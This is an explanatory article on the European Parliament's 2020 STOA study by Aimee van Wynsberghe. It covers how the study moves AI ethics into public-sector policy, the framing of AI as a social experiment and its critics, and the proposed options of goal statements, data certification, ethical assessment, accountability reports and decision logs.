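# The European Parliament study "Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy" (STOA, June 2020)

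## Who wrote the study, for whom and why

*Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* is a study that the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) published in June 2020. Its sole author is the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who then worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. She asked how to move from AI ethics, which had already produced many lists of principles, to specific policy and legislation. She argues that a public body that wants to use AI should treat doing so as an experiment on society, work through the system's ethical problems before putting it into service, and record its ethical decisions. This account of her argument follows the Parliament's own summary, *Artificial intelligence* by Kritikos (2020), and the official abstract, STOA's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), both of which carry the study's title.

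### A study for the Parliament

STOA is a body of members of the Parliament that commissions studies on technology, usually from outside experts. It describes these studies as independent assessments of the impact of new technologies, with policy options for the Parliament to consider. A related study of March 2020, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* by Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, shows the usual division of work. STOA requested it, academics at the University of the West of England drafted it, and the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of the European Parliamentary Research Service, managed it.

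A STOA study advises the Parliament without binding it or stating its position. The European Parliamentary Research Service prints a standard notice that the author alone is responsible for the content, for example in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* by Evas (2020). The Parliament takes positions by voting. By November 2020, according to the research service's *What is the European Parliament's position on artificial intelligence* (2020), it had proposed, among other things, that operators of high-risk AI should be liable for resulting harm without proof of fault (strict liability).

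Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the Socialists and Democrats group who chaired STOA at the time, proposed van Wynsberghe's study. STOA's project record dates the work from April 2019 to June 2020. Kaili had also proposed the study by Bird and colleagues, who mapped the ethical concerns about AI and the guidelines written in response, and found gaps in those guidelines, including one on assigning responsibility. Van Wynsberghe took up the next question, what to do with this guidance, but her project had already run for eleven months when their study came out, so it was not simply a reply to them.

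Van Wynsberghe was appointed to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). The group's 52 members came from universities, civil society and industry. They wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which her study builds on and works out how to apply. STOA's word "independent" therefore fits her relation to the Parliament better than her relation to the Guidelines.

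Aimee van Wynsberghe's background was in robotics more than in law. She began her career with surgical robots in Canada, according to the World Economic Forum's page *Aimee van Wynsberghe*, and she co-directed the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. *The Human in the Middle* (Clarke, Skoufalos and Klasko, 2021), the proceedings of a December 2019 symposium on health care, lists her as assistant professor of robotics and ethics at Delft. She has since moved to the University of Bonn, where she holds a chair in the applied ethics of AI.

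The study appeared while the EU institutions were deciding what to do about AI. Four days before Kritikos published his summary, Boucher (2020) introduced another STOA study and noted that the Commission had just closed the consultation on its White Paper on AI and that the Parliament had voted to launch a special committee on the subject. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021) lists three STOA studies on AI for June 2020: this one, Boucher's general introduction to the technology, and a study of how the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, affects AI.

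### The gap between principles and practice

By 2019, many organisations had published ethical principles for AI. Jobin and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed policy recommendations from Intel, a declaration by the international conference of data protection commissioners, a Council of Europe charter on AI in judicial systems and the ethical guidelines of a Finnish financial group, among others. The number kept growing, and four years later Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 such documents in *Worldwide AI ethics*.

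In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) thought this abundance was good for the debate but less helpful to an organisation in the EU that wanted to know which rules to follow. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the Commission's expert group, asked what steps a developer should take to ensure human autonomy and what measures a deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) should adopt to ensure transparency, questions that a list of principles does not answer.

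Some researchers had begun to answer with design methods, such as privacy-by-design, which makes data protection part of a product from the start. Kritikos asks whether such technical solutions are enough to reach policy and legislation. He says they leave open who is responsible, how to apply the many frameworks consistently to data, algorithms and actual use, and whether anyone monitors or enforces the result. These are institutional questions that a programmer can't settle, such as which authority will check a privacy safeguard built into a system.

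A principle is also easy to adopt when it doesn't require anyone in particular to act. Critics call it "ethics-washing" when organisations profess ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules they want to avoid. According to Smuha, the expert group did more than write another list of principles because it did not want voluntary guidelines to become a public relations exercise.

In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) found few clear shifts in government policy traceable to a particular set of principles. She allows that it may have been too early to judge, since most of the principles were less than two years old and policy takes time, or that the principles may have reached the limit of what they could do. Van Wynsberghe's project makes most sense on the second explanation, or at least on the view that waiting would not be enough.

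By September 2019, five months into the project, others were already calling for legally binding instruments, including common rules on transparency and common requirements for assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights. The Parliament's research service summarised these calls in a briefing paper, which the law firm Covington reported on in *European Parliamentary Research Service issues a briefing paper* (2019).

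### The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

With the Guidelines, the Commission tried to rise above the many other texts on AI ethics. The expert group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The text, which is not binding, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well.

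From the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law the group drew four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result). From these it derived seven requirements, which are more concrete:

1. Human agency and oversight: AI should leave people able to make informed decisions, and human beings should oversee it.
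2. Technical robustness and safety: a system should be accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: besides protecting privacy, organisations should look after the quality and integrity of their data and control access to it.
4. Transparency: organisations should make systems traceable, explain decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.
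5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve the groups that have a stake in them.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and should be sustainable.
7. Accountability: there should be mechanisms for holding someone responsible for a system and its outcomes, for auditing its algorithms, data and design, and for giving redress.

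The third chapter of the group's guidelines turns each requirement into questions for organisations to ask themselves. Organisations tried out this assessment list between June and December 2019, and Stix reports that the trial included 50 day-long interviews with selected companies. The final version came out in July 2020, a month after van Wynsberghe's study, so she finished before the official tool for much the same job was ready.

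Even so, the list left her question largely unanswered. It is a voluntary self-assessment, so no outside body has to see the answers. The Guidelines also address "AI practitioners" in general, a term that covers everyone who develops or deploys AI or uses it other than as a consumer. It is hard to hold any one of these people responsible for a duty they all share. STOA had asked van Wynsberghe to recommend what specific stakeholders should do.

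Stix also records complaints that industry had too much influence on the Guidelines, that the expert group blurred its "red lines" (uses of AI to rule out altogether), and that no governance structures existed to give the document real effect. The last complaint bears on van Wynsberghe's subject. Yet Stix counts the Guidelines among the few sets of principles that influenced policy, since the Commission drew on the seven requirements when it first sketched legal obligations for high-risk systems in 2020. Smuha and Stix both coordinated the expert group at some point, so neither is a neutral source, but the Commission's use of the requirements can be checked without relying on them.

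### What is new about AI

Van Wynsberghe first explains what AI is and why it deserves ethical attention of its own, then turns to policy. Kritikos highlights three features from her account. He gives no examples, so the ones here are hypothetical.

The first feature is the "black box", a model whose workings people cannot follow even when they can see its inputs and outputs. Suppose a welfare office selects claims for a fraud check using a model trained on years of old files, and the model gives one claim a score of 0.87. The caseworker can see the score and could even inspect the model's parameters, which may be millions of numbers, but she would not find a reason in them that she could put in a letter to the claimant. If the office had used a handwritten rule, such as "check every claim that lists two addresses", she could have quoted it.

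Accuracy and fairness can conflict. Suppose a tax office is choosing whom to audit in two districts of 1,000 taxpayers each, and 100 returns in the first district and 200 in the second contain serious errors. A perfectly accurate model flags exactly those 300 people, so it flags residents of the second district twice as often. Now suppose the office decides that fairness means auditing both districts at the same rate. If it still audits 300 people, it has to choose 150 in each district. At best, it then audits 50 people in the first district whose returns have no serious errors and misses 50 faulty returns in the second. That makes 100 mistakes in 2,000 cases, so accuracy falls from 100 to 95 per cent.

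The severity of the conflict depends on the definition of fairness. If the office means that an honest taxpayer should run the same risk of an audit in either district, the perfect model is already fair, because it flags no honest taxpayer anywhere. Real models make mistakes, so meeting this definition can also reduce their accuracy. The accuracy figure can mislead too. Predictive policing, which Kritikos cites as a case of both promise and danger, uses past records to forecast crime. If the police patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than another, their records will show more crime there whatever the true rates were, and a model can match the records closely while being wrong about the neighbourhoods. Somebody has to choose a definition of fairness and defend it, because the right one can't be calculated. When commenters on the expert group's draft asked what to do if principles conflict,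 the group added a section on trade-offs, in which it held that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found.

Finally, van Wynsberghe treats AI as a socio-technical system, made up of people, rules and machines working together. Two welfare offices, for example, might use the same fraud model. In one, caseworkers have an hour for each flagged claim and are free to overrule the model's score. In the other, they have three minutes and must justify every departure from the score to a manager. In the second office the score largely determines the decision, which testing the model alone would not reveal. The expert group had taken a similar view. Smuha recounts that when critics objected that only people can deserve trust, the group replied that "trustworthy AI" also refers to the people and processes around the machine.

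### Ethics as work, and the choice of public services

If the hard part lies in choices like these, further principles will not help much, since the tax office already knows that it should be fair. Van Wynsberghe argues, in Kritikos's summary, that the AI debate should use ethics for more than generating principles. Clarke and colleagues quote her talk at the December 2019 symposium, where she called ethics "an ongoing process, not a checklist". In health care, she wanted design teams to consider ethics from the start, when they can still ask who will use a product, how, and under what conditions. She thought that a medical ethicist on the team could help to uncover and reduce risks. Ethics in this sense is work that someone does on a particular system. For the tax office, it would mean comparing the definitions of fairness, working out how each would affect people in the two districts, and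 choosing one for stated reasons.

Van Wynsberghe proposes record-keeping to address a fair worry that an administrator might have, that an ongoing process is harder to inspect than a checklist. STOA describes the systematic logging of ethical procedures and decisions, before an organisation deploys a system, as the first step towards giving ethics a crucial role. A log cannot make a decision good, but it lets someone outside the office see that there was a decision and dispute it.

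STOA says it focuses on public services because they have to be unusually transparent, have to respect democratic values, and depend on being seen as legitimate. The abstract does not explain these reasons, but the thinking behind them is easy to infer. People who distrust their welfare office cannot go to another one, as they could with a shop. The office also gets its powers from elected legislators and owes reasons to the people whose claims it refuses. Its officials may be unable to give those reasons if they rely on a black-box system. An earlier STOA study, on algorithmic transparency and accountability, had already made accountability in the public sector's use of algorithms one of its four policy options.

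The choice narrows the study. Private banks that score borrowers and employers that screen applicants raise the same problems of opacity and fairness, but van Wynsberghe's options do not directly address these banks or employers. The study does cover companies that create AI for use in what STOA calls "the public arena". That plainly includes the supplier of a welfare office's fraud detection model, but it is less clear whether it includes a firm that runs face recognition cameras in a shopping centre.

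## The argument that AI in public services is a social experiment

According to STOA, van Wynsberghe bases her policy options on a framing of "AI as a social experiment". A social experiment in this sense is the introduction into society of a technology whose effects nobody can yet judge from experience. Kritikos supplies the parts of the argument, which fit together as follows:

1. There is little operational experience with AI, that is, experience with systems in actual use.
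2. Public bodies therefore cannot fully predict how a system will affect people.
3. Putting the system into service is then, in effect, an experiment on those people.
4. Experiments on people need ethical limits set in advance, conditions that ensure somebody learns from them, and constant monitoring.

A welfare office, for example, might use a model to choose which claims to check for fraud. It can test the model on old files to find out how often the model would have been right, but it cannot learn from them whether caseworkers will stop reading claims that get low scores, or whether honest claimants will give up benefits for fear of an investigation. It finds that out by using the model on real claimants.

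The fourth step is a comparison with medicine. *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2016), a blog on ethics and technology, compares the launch of the iPhone with that of a new cancer drug. The iPhone went on sale without the decade of trials the drug would have needed, although its effects on society were just as uncertain.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, gives the fullest statement of the argument, though he writes about new technology in general. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) derives 16 conditions for an acceptable social experiment. Kritikos uses much the same vocabulary, including "operational experience" and "epistemological constraints" (van de Poel's term for the conditions that ensure learning). Van Wynsberghe probably drew on the framework, since she worked at the same university, where a research group planned to adapt it to policy,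 according to TU Delft's *New Technologies as Social Experiments*. But neither Kritikos nor STOA mentions van de Poel or his 16 conditions in presenting her study, so the conditions are evidence of what treating a technology as a social experiment can require, not of what she proposed.

### The control dilemma

Van de Poel starts from the control dilemma, which David Collingridge formulated in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, it may be so entrenched that they can hardly change it. The welfare office could easily drop the fraud model in the first month, but would have few grounds for doing so. After five years it might have good reason to drop the model, but this would be harder if its experienced investigators had left.

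Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction, so that designers can avoid harm from the start. Van de Poel approves of the aim but thinks surprises will remain. He adds that prediction can draw attention to thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanorobots that eats all the matter on the planet. Even Eric Drexler, who came up with the scenario, has said that other concerns about nanotechnology deserve more attention.

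The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. Van de Poel takes this idea from Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reform to revolutionary change, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought planners know too little to do better than "muddle through" in small steps. The welfare office might use the model in one district for six months and extend it only if the results justify that. Van de Poel thinks society experiments with new technology anyway, and the choice is whether to do so deliberately and responsibly.

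### Why individual consent fails

The usual safeguard in medicine is informed consent. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, wanted to apply it to technology too. Van de Poel gives three reasons why this fails. First, it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Second, each of those people could veto the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else. A patient can refuse a drug without depriving other patients of it, but a resident who refuses the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant would stop the plant for the whole town. Third, people cannot give informed consent to unknown risks.

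As a fallback, Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of people with similar interests and exposure could consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If so, a single member could again veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, the procedure may be justifiable, but it is doubtful whether it still counts as consent.

He therefore went back to the principles behind the rules of medical research: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He took three codes on research with human subjects, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule", and labelled each article with the principles it serves. The four principles covered nearly everything, but two articles also assigned duties to particular people, so he added a fifth label, responsibility. He then considered whether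 each rule made sense for technology. He kept some almost unchanged, such as subjects' right to withdraw. He dropped the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can work out that balance when the risks are unknown, and required only a reasonable expectation of benefit.

The result, in paraphrase, is as follows. To avoid harm, those who introduce a technology should:

1. first use other reasonable ways of learning about its risks and benefits;
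2. monitor data and risks, with due regard for privacy;
3. be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment;
4. contain risks as far as is reasonable;
5. scale up deliberately, to prevent large-scale harm and learn more;
6. keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in, where switching to another technology becomes too hard;
7. avoid experiments that weaken society's resilience.

To do good, and to make responsibilities clear, they should:

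8. have reason to expect social benefits;
9. settle who is responsible for each stage, from setting up the experiment to stopping it.

To respect autonomy, they should:

10. inform the subjects;
11. obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies;
12. give subjects influence over the experiment at every stage;
13. let subjects withdraw.

To be just, they should:

14. leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit;
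15. distribute hazards and benefits fairly;
16. reverse any harm or, where that is impossible, compensate for it.

Van de Poel says the conditions are prima facie obligations, not a checklist. Each one holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects experience to lead to revisions.

### What the conditions would demand of a public authority

An authority can stop an experiment only if it still has another way of doing the work. The welfare office would have to keep some investigators who can select claims without the model, and sign a contract that it can leave early. It also has to be willing to stop, which is harder if the finance ministry has already budgeted for the savings. European biofuel policy became hard to change for a similar reason. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in their *Editors' Overview* of the journal issue that included van de Poel's article, summarise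 a study by Lotte Asveld of how the EU became locked into first-generation biofuels. When doubts about these fuels grew, many member states had an economic interest in them and fiercely resisted a change of policy.

Democratic approval requires more than public authorities' existing accountability to elected bodies. A parliament that votes for a digitalisation budget has hardly approved an experiment on benefit claimants. Even an explicit vote may not protect claimants, because most voters do not claim welfare benefits and may be happy to approve an experiment whose risks fall on those who do. Van de Poel recognises the danger of a tyranny of the majority and relies on the subjects' influence, their right to withdraw and the three conditions of justice to prevent it.

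The right to withdraw is the weakest of these safeguards in a state service, since a claimant cannot take her claim elsewhere. The office could let her opt out of the model and have a caseworker judge her claim instead. This might work well for a model that helps to calculate payments, but it would not work for fraud detection, because people committing fraud would be the first to opt out. Since the conditions are only prima facie obligations, the office could argue that catching fraud overrides the right to withdraw. It should then have to do more to meet the other conditions, because it has removed one of the protections that made majority approval acceptable.

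Claimants are also vulnerable, since many are poor, ill or unused to dealing with officials. The office can't leave them out of an experiment that is about them, and the main benefit of catching fraud goes to the taxpayer. The remaining option is extra protection, such as a rule that nobody's payments stop until a caseworker has examined the case. Existing policy may help little here. In *Responsible management of social experiments*, Robaey and Simons (2015) compared policy approaches to uncertain technologies with six values behind responsible experimentation and found that the approaches fell short, particularly on justice.

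The last condition depends on how quickly the office finds its mistakes. It can repay a month's benefit with interest, but money is a poor substitute if a family has lost its home in the meantime. Jan Bergen, whose work Doorn and colleagues also summarise, is stricter than van de Poel and holds that an experiment is responsible only if people can stop it and undo its consequences. Few decisions about people's income would pass that test unless the office delayed their effects.

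### Whether it is an experiment at all

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that introducing a technology is not an experiment in the scientific sense, especially when the technology depends on laws and operators as well as machines. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, controls the conditions and does not change the system itself until the experiment is over. A welfare office testing an AI model is part of the system, since its managers set targets for the caseworkers, who adapt to the model. The supplier may also update the software during the test. By Kroes's standard, a significant change of this kind ends the experiment or begins a new one.

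Van de Poel largely concedes the point. He writes that social experiments have no clearly identifiable, trained experimenter, and that engineers, companies, governments or even society itself may carry them out. People learn from them by trial and error instead of by testing hypotheses. In the same journal issue, Viola Schiaffonati distinguishes control through prediction from control that people exercise after a technology has entered society. A welfare office could have only the second kind of control over many of the effects.

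Kroes seems right about the word "experiment", but the moral argument does not depend on it. The office exposes people to risks it does not understand, which calls for safeguards whether or not a scientist would call this an experiment. His objection more seriously weakens the assumption that somebody is in control. A ministry may order the system, a company may build it and a local office may run it, each believing that another is watching for harm. The ninth condition, on responsibilities, matters most in such a case.

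It is also unclear when an experiment ends. For van de Poel, a bridge of a known design is not experimental, while Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, clearly was when it came out. Cleveland State University's *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats this as a matter of degree, so even a new bridge may be slightly experimental. Long experience with a technology may also not cover every aspect of it. Van de Poel notes that fifty years of nuclear power provide little evidence about storing waste for 10,000 years. Van de Poel, Mehos and Asveld think that an event such as the Fukushima disaster can start the experimental process again after it has ended.

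Widespread use is therefore not enough to make an AI system no longer experimental. A fraud model may have been used for ten years in one country and still be experimental in another with different benefits, records and caseworkers. The danger is that AI systems will always count as experimental. The philosopher John Dewey regarded every new policy as a kind of experiment, and if he was right, calling AI an experiment gives no reason to take more care with it than with any other new policy. The framing is most useful if the safeguards vary with how much is unknown and how badly things could go wrong.

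### Restraint or licence

"Experiment" can also serve as an excuse, since people expect some experiments to fail. The philosopher Martin Peterson objected in 2013 that the framing replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is "an ethically acceptable social experiment". The quoted wording comes from Oxford University Press's *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a chapter summary for Peterson's textbook. According to the summary, the new question may be easier to answer. Van de Poel replied to Peterson in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). Peterson returned to the dispute in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), where he criticised three possible motives for the framing.

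The new question is easier in one respect, because an auditor can check whether an office has a procedure for stopping a system without predicting what the system will do. But suppose a ministry wants to score citizens for political loyalty, and proposes a small, closely monitored trial that it can stop at any time. The problem is the trial's purpose, which most of the 16 conditions barely cover. The ministry would have to show an expected social benefit, but it may sincerely believe there is one. Simons (2025), in *Political philosophy of experimentation*, draws on the philosopher Gilbert Hottois to ask the broader question of whether we want to live in the world that science and technology are building. An authority should answer that question before it designs a trial.

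Van de Poel's conditions, applied strictly, would still restrict much public-sector AI. An office would first have to learn all it could from tests on old files, then start small, and avoid systems it could not switch off. But a stronger reason can override a condition, and if the office that wants the system also decides when this happens, the framework restrains it very little.

Kritikos describes van Wynsberghe's proposal as "a precautionary approach that is adapted to the realities and risks of AI". Van de Poel, however, criticises precautionary approaches because he thinks they rest on scenarios of unknown probability and can keep people from noticing what actually happens. In its strict form, the precautionary principle means banning a new technology until its supporters show that it will do no significant harm, as explained by the philosopher Ryan Muldoon of the University at Buffalo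 (2019), who rejects the principle for most technologies. No social experiment could meet that demand, because its effects become known only through use. Ronnie Hawkins, writing on genetically modified organisms, accordingly offers the experimental view as an alternative to the precautionary principle.

Kritikos evidently means something milder, that an authority should take care beforehand and keep watching afterwards. Van de Poel could accept that, since he too wants to contain risks and test before use. Their emphasis still differs, because STOA's abstract stresses logging ethical decisions before deployment, which works best for problems that somebody has foreseen. The authority has to catch other problems through the constant monitoring that Kritikos mentions, and monitoring helps only if the authority is free to act on what it finds.

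### Later uses of the framing

In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) cites her STOA study when she writes that AI "must be conceptualized as a social experiment conducted on society", and she now wants safeguards for the planet as well as for people. She says public and private institutions should assess whether the carbon footprint of training a model is proportionate to its task, especially when the state uses it. She also says developers should use software that predicts a training run's emissions, so that they can stop the run if emissions would be too high. She adds that society chooses whether to use AI at all, so for her the framing does not presuppose that deployment will go ahead. Her environmental case hardly needs the framing, though, because if developers can estimate emissions in advance, the harm is predictable and ordinary limits can deal with it.

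Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, apply van de Poel's framework to AI and robots at work, with warehouses as their main case. They cite Amazon, where workers suffered serious injuries after the company brought in robots to make jobs safer. Employees, like welfare claimants, depend on the organisation that experiments on them. Hosseini and colleagues note that workers may feel obliged to accept tracking devices that are officially voluntary. They endorse the right to withdraw in one sentence but omit it from the table summarising their guidelines. The table also replaces approval by a democratic body with approval by all relevant affected parties, which brings back van de Poel's problem of the veto.

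More recent work on field experiments comes close to the same argument. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that researchers who get credit for deployment alone have an incentive to hand over a model and move on. It holds that researchers owe it to the people directly affected by a field experiment to design it so that society learns as much as possible. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) discusses a University of Zurich experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts tried to change the minds of Reddit users, which set off an international debate about ethics. The paper warns against treating the freedom to experiment as permission to experiment without checks. Critics of the Zurich experiment knew which researchers to address. A welfare office that buys a fraud model does not look like a research team, although it may know no more about the effects, and its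 claimants may not know that they are part of an experiment.

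## The policy options and how each would work

Kritikos calls van Wynsberghe's range of policy options extensive, but he names only the three he considers most applicable to the debate about regulating AI: a certification scheme for "data hygiene", a demonstration that the use of AI has clear goals, and an accountability report. The accountability report responds to an ethical technology assessment, which is therefore a fourth task. He describes the full set of options as a "meta-ethical technology assessment framework", by which he seems to mean a framework for carrying out ethical technology assessments. The phrase has little to do with metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean.

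Kritikos does not put the tasks in order, but starting with the goal makes sense. People need to know what the system is for before they can judge whether data are suitable or whether a harm is worth risking.

### A demonstration of clear goals

Suppose a welfare office checks 1,000 claims a year and finds overpayments in 200 of them. If it uses AI to detect fraud, a clear goal would be to find 300 overpayments with the same 1,000 checks, because a trial could show that the model falls short. "Using AI to make fraud detection more efficient" is too vague, since almost any result could count as success.

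Stating the goal this precisely can also show the office, before it pays for a model, that overpayments are the wrong thing to predict if it wants to catch fraud. An overpayment may also come from a claimant's honest mistake or the office's own error, so a model that predicts overpayments will flag people who struggle with forms as well as people who lie on them.

The statement is still useful after the purchase. If the office later passes the scores to the housing department, anyone who has read the original goal can point out that nobody assessed the model for that use.

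A clear goal can still be a bad one, such as scoring citizens for political loyalty. Kritikos says that the options align AI products with values and principles that put human well-being first, so van Wynsberghe presumably expects more than clarity. But Kritikos does not say who would judge the goal, whether that person could reject it, or how much a "demonstration" requires. It could be a paragraph of text or evidence that the model would find more overpayments than two extra investigators would for the same money.

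### The data hygiene certificate

A buyer usually cannot inspect the data behind a system, so the certificate would give them some information about it. Its value depends on what the certifier looks for. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claimants each, and the office has overpaid 100 people in each district. Investigators checked randomly chosen claimants, 400 in the first district and 100 in the second, and found 40 and 10 overpayments. A model that learns only from the list of known overpayments will treat the first district as four times as risky as the second, although the true rates are the same.

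Every record on that list may be accurate, so a certifier who looked only for typing errors, duplicates and empty fields would pass the data. Claimants need a certifier who also asks how the records came about, and who would then notice that investigators found overpayments in 10 per cent of the claims they checked in each district. The word "hygiene" suggests the narrower inspection. Kritikos does not say which kind of inspection van Wynsberghe has in mind, who would issue the certificate, or how long it would last.

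Something similar now exists on the market. In November 2025 the certification company SGS announced that it had issued the first certificate under ISO/IEC 5259-3, an international standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning (*World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management*, 2025). The certificate went to AI Clearing, which analyses infrastructure projects. It covers how the company manages the quality of its data, not whether a particular dataset is fit for a particular use. A welfare office would want to know both. The announcement does not connect the certificate with van Wynsberghe's proposal.

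A certificate can also go out of date when the data change. Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology, researched and prototyped a "trustmark" for digital products but decided against creating one. Kitcher and James explain in *We're Not Yet Ready for a Trustmark for Technology* that digital products "aren't like bananas", because software updates and new data keep altering them and public attitudes to them shift. If a supplier retrains its fraud model in September on another year of files, a certificate from March no longer covers all the data. The scheme could require a new certificate after every major change, but suppliers would have to pay for each one, and some might put off improvements to avoid the expense.

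Sound data alone do not prevent bias. A later STOA study of how biases in datasets affect automated decisions, which García Higuera (2022) introduced on the blog of the Parliament's research service (EPRS), calls for work against bias at every stage: when developers gather and prepare data, when they build, train and evaluate the model, and when an organisation applies it to people. A data certificate covers only the first of these stages. Suppose the welfare office's data are faultless, but the developers reward the model for finding large overpayments. Families with several children receive larger benefits, so the model will concentrate on them, even though the certifier had no reason to object to the data.

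### The ethical technology assessment

Finding a problem like that requires looking at the whole system, which is the purpose of the ethical technology assessment. Palm and Hansson proposed this method in 2006. It is a structured search for a technology's ethical problems that begins before anyone uses the technology.

Technology assessment itself is older. In *Anything new under the sun?*, Casiraghi (2023) traces how public institutions adopted successive methods for judging new technologies. The United States created an Office of Technology Assessment, which later closed but inspired several European initiatives from the 1980s onwards. Casiraghi links the American practice to the government's wish for more control over scientific research. Assessments for legislatures usually cover a technology in general, such as genetic engineering. Van Wynsberghe asks for a narrower assessment that a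 particular organisation can complete for a particular system.

Kritikos reports that she regards the method as a viable way to uncover ethical issues from the outset, but he does not list its questions or steps. In the welfare office, an assessor might follow a claim from the application form to the letter that stops a payment, and ask at each point who could suffer. The assessor might find that people who speak the country's language poorly make more mistakes on the form, and that the model therefore flags them more often. The office could miss this even with a clear goal and certified data, because the mistakes and overpayments are real.

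The assessor's findings will depend on whom she talks to. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a report on policies for algorithms, notes that it is hard to give the public a clear way to take part in impact assessments. Public participation matters because claimants know things that don't appear in technical documents. A mother who has been investigated can tell the assessor that a payment suspended in the last week of the month means missed rent, when the assessment might otherwise describe the suspension as a short administrative delay.

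### The accountability report

The organisation then writes an accountability report in response to the assessment. In the language case, the office might rewrite the form in simpler words and test the model again. It might instead keep the form and have an interpreter phone every flagged claimant before an investigation begins. It might also do nothing because the savings matter more, but it would still have to say so in the report.

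This guards against the client ignoring the expert's advice, as often happens. It also separates finding a problem from deciding what to do about it. An ethicist can point out that the model burdens one group more than another, but the office and the politicians above it, not the ethicist, have the mandate to decide how much fraud the public should tolerate to reduce that burden.

Separating the two documents achieves little if the same team writes both, since people rarely raise a problem that they would then have to explain away. Kritikos does not say whether the office would have to publish the report, whether an authority would examine it, or whether an inadequate response would stop the system from going into service. If no one examines the report, an office could answer "we accept this risk" to every finding and still meet the option's requirements.

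### What a log can prove

Logging ethical decisions before deployment, as STOA recommends, has two advantages. Changing a form or a contract costs less before launch than afterwards, and an official who writes down her reasons before she knows the results cannot adjust them to fit. For example, if the model turned out to flag many large families, an entry from before the launch would show whether the office had foreseen and accepted this or had never considered it. Without that entry, the office could claim either a year later.

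If nobody can alter the entries without leaving a trace, the log can show who decided something, when, what they knew and what reasons they gave, but not whether those were their real reasons. It is also weak evidence about what it leaves out. An empty space under "effects on disabled claimants" may mean that nobody raised the subject, or that someone did and a manager preferred not to record it. The more an entry could hurt its author later, the stronger the temptation to omit it. An office could reduce this risk by letting the assessor write in the log directly.

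A log can be accurate at launch and soon go out of date. Suppose a new law makes self-employed claimants report their income every month instead of every year. Many miss a month at first, and the model treats the gaps as signs of fraud. The goal was clear, the data were sound when the certifier saw them, and the assessor could not have known about the law. The office would need to keep logging after launch to catch such errors.

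The British government has a comparable approach for its own staff. Its *Data and AI Ethics Framework* tells public-sector teams working on AI or data projects to use a self-assessment tool alongside it. The tool helps them record information and share what they have learned, so later teams can avoid the same mistakes. Outsiders who want to hold a team to account need something different, because the team decides what to write about itself.

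### Who does the work and who pays

Kritikos lists some difficulties that van Wynsberghe raised with her own proposal, but does not give her answers. The difficulties are the role of ethicists and the division of tasks in the assessment, the cost (especially for small and medium-sized firms), and the "horizontal" nature of the process, which would be the same for every sector.

Ethicists have no licence or qualifying exam. Public bodies have usually avoided deciding who counts as one by appointing people from a mix of fields. According to Casiraghi, the American commission that wrote the founding principles for research on human subjects in the 1970s had five scientists and six non-scientists, who included social scientists and theologians. The European Commission's first advisory group on the ethics of biotechnology, from 1991, had six members drawn from science, law, philosophy and theology.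 Few welfare offices could assemble such a panel for every piece of software.

Public offices could train their own staff instead of hiring an ethicist. *Digital ethics by design*, by Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, evaluated whether a course could enable public-sector professionals to put ethical principles into practice. The course taught Design for Values, an approach that builds values into a technology during its design. Trained staff know the office and its claimants better than an outside ethicist does, but their manager may want the system finished quickly. An outside ethicist faces similar pressure if the office chooses and pays her. Van Wynsberghe wants ethicists on design teams, but someone who helped to design a system is poorly placed to assess it. The safest arrangement would probably use one ethicist for the design and another for the assessment, which would add to the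 cost.

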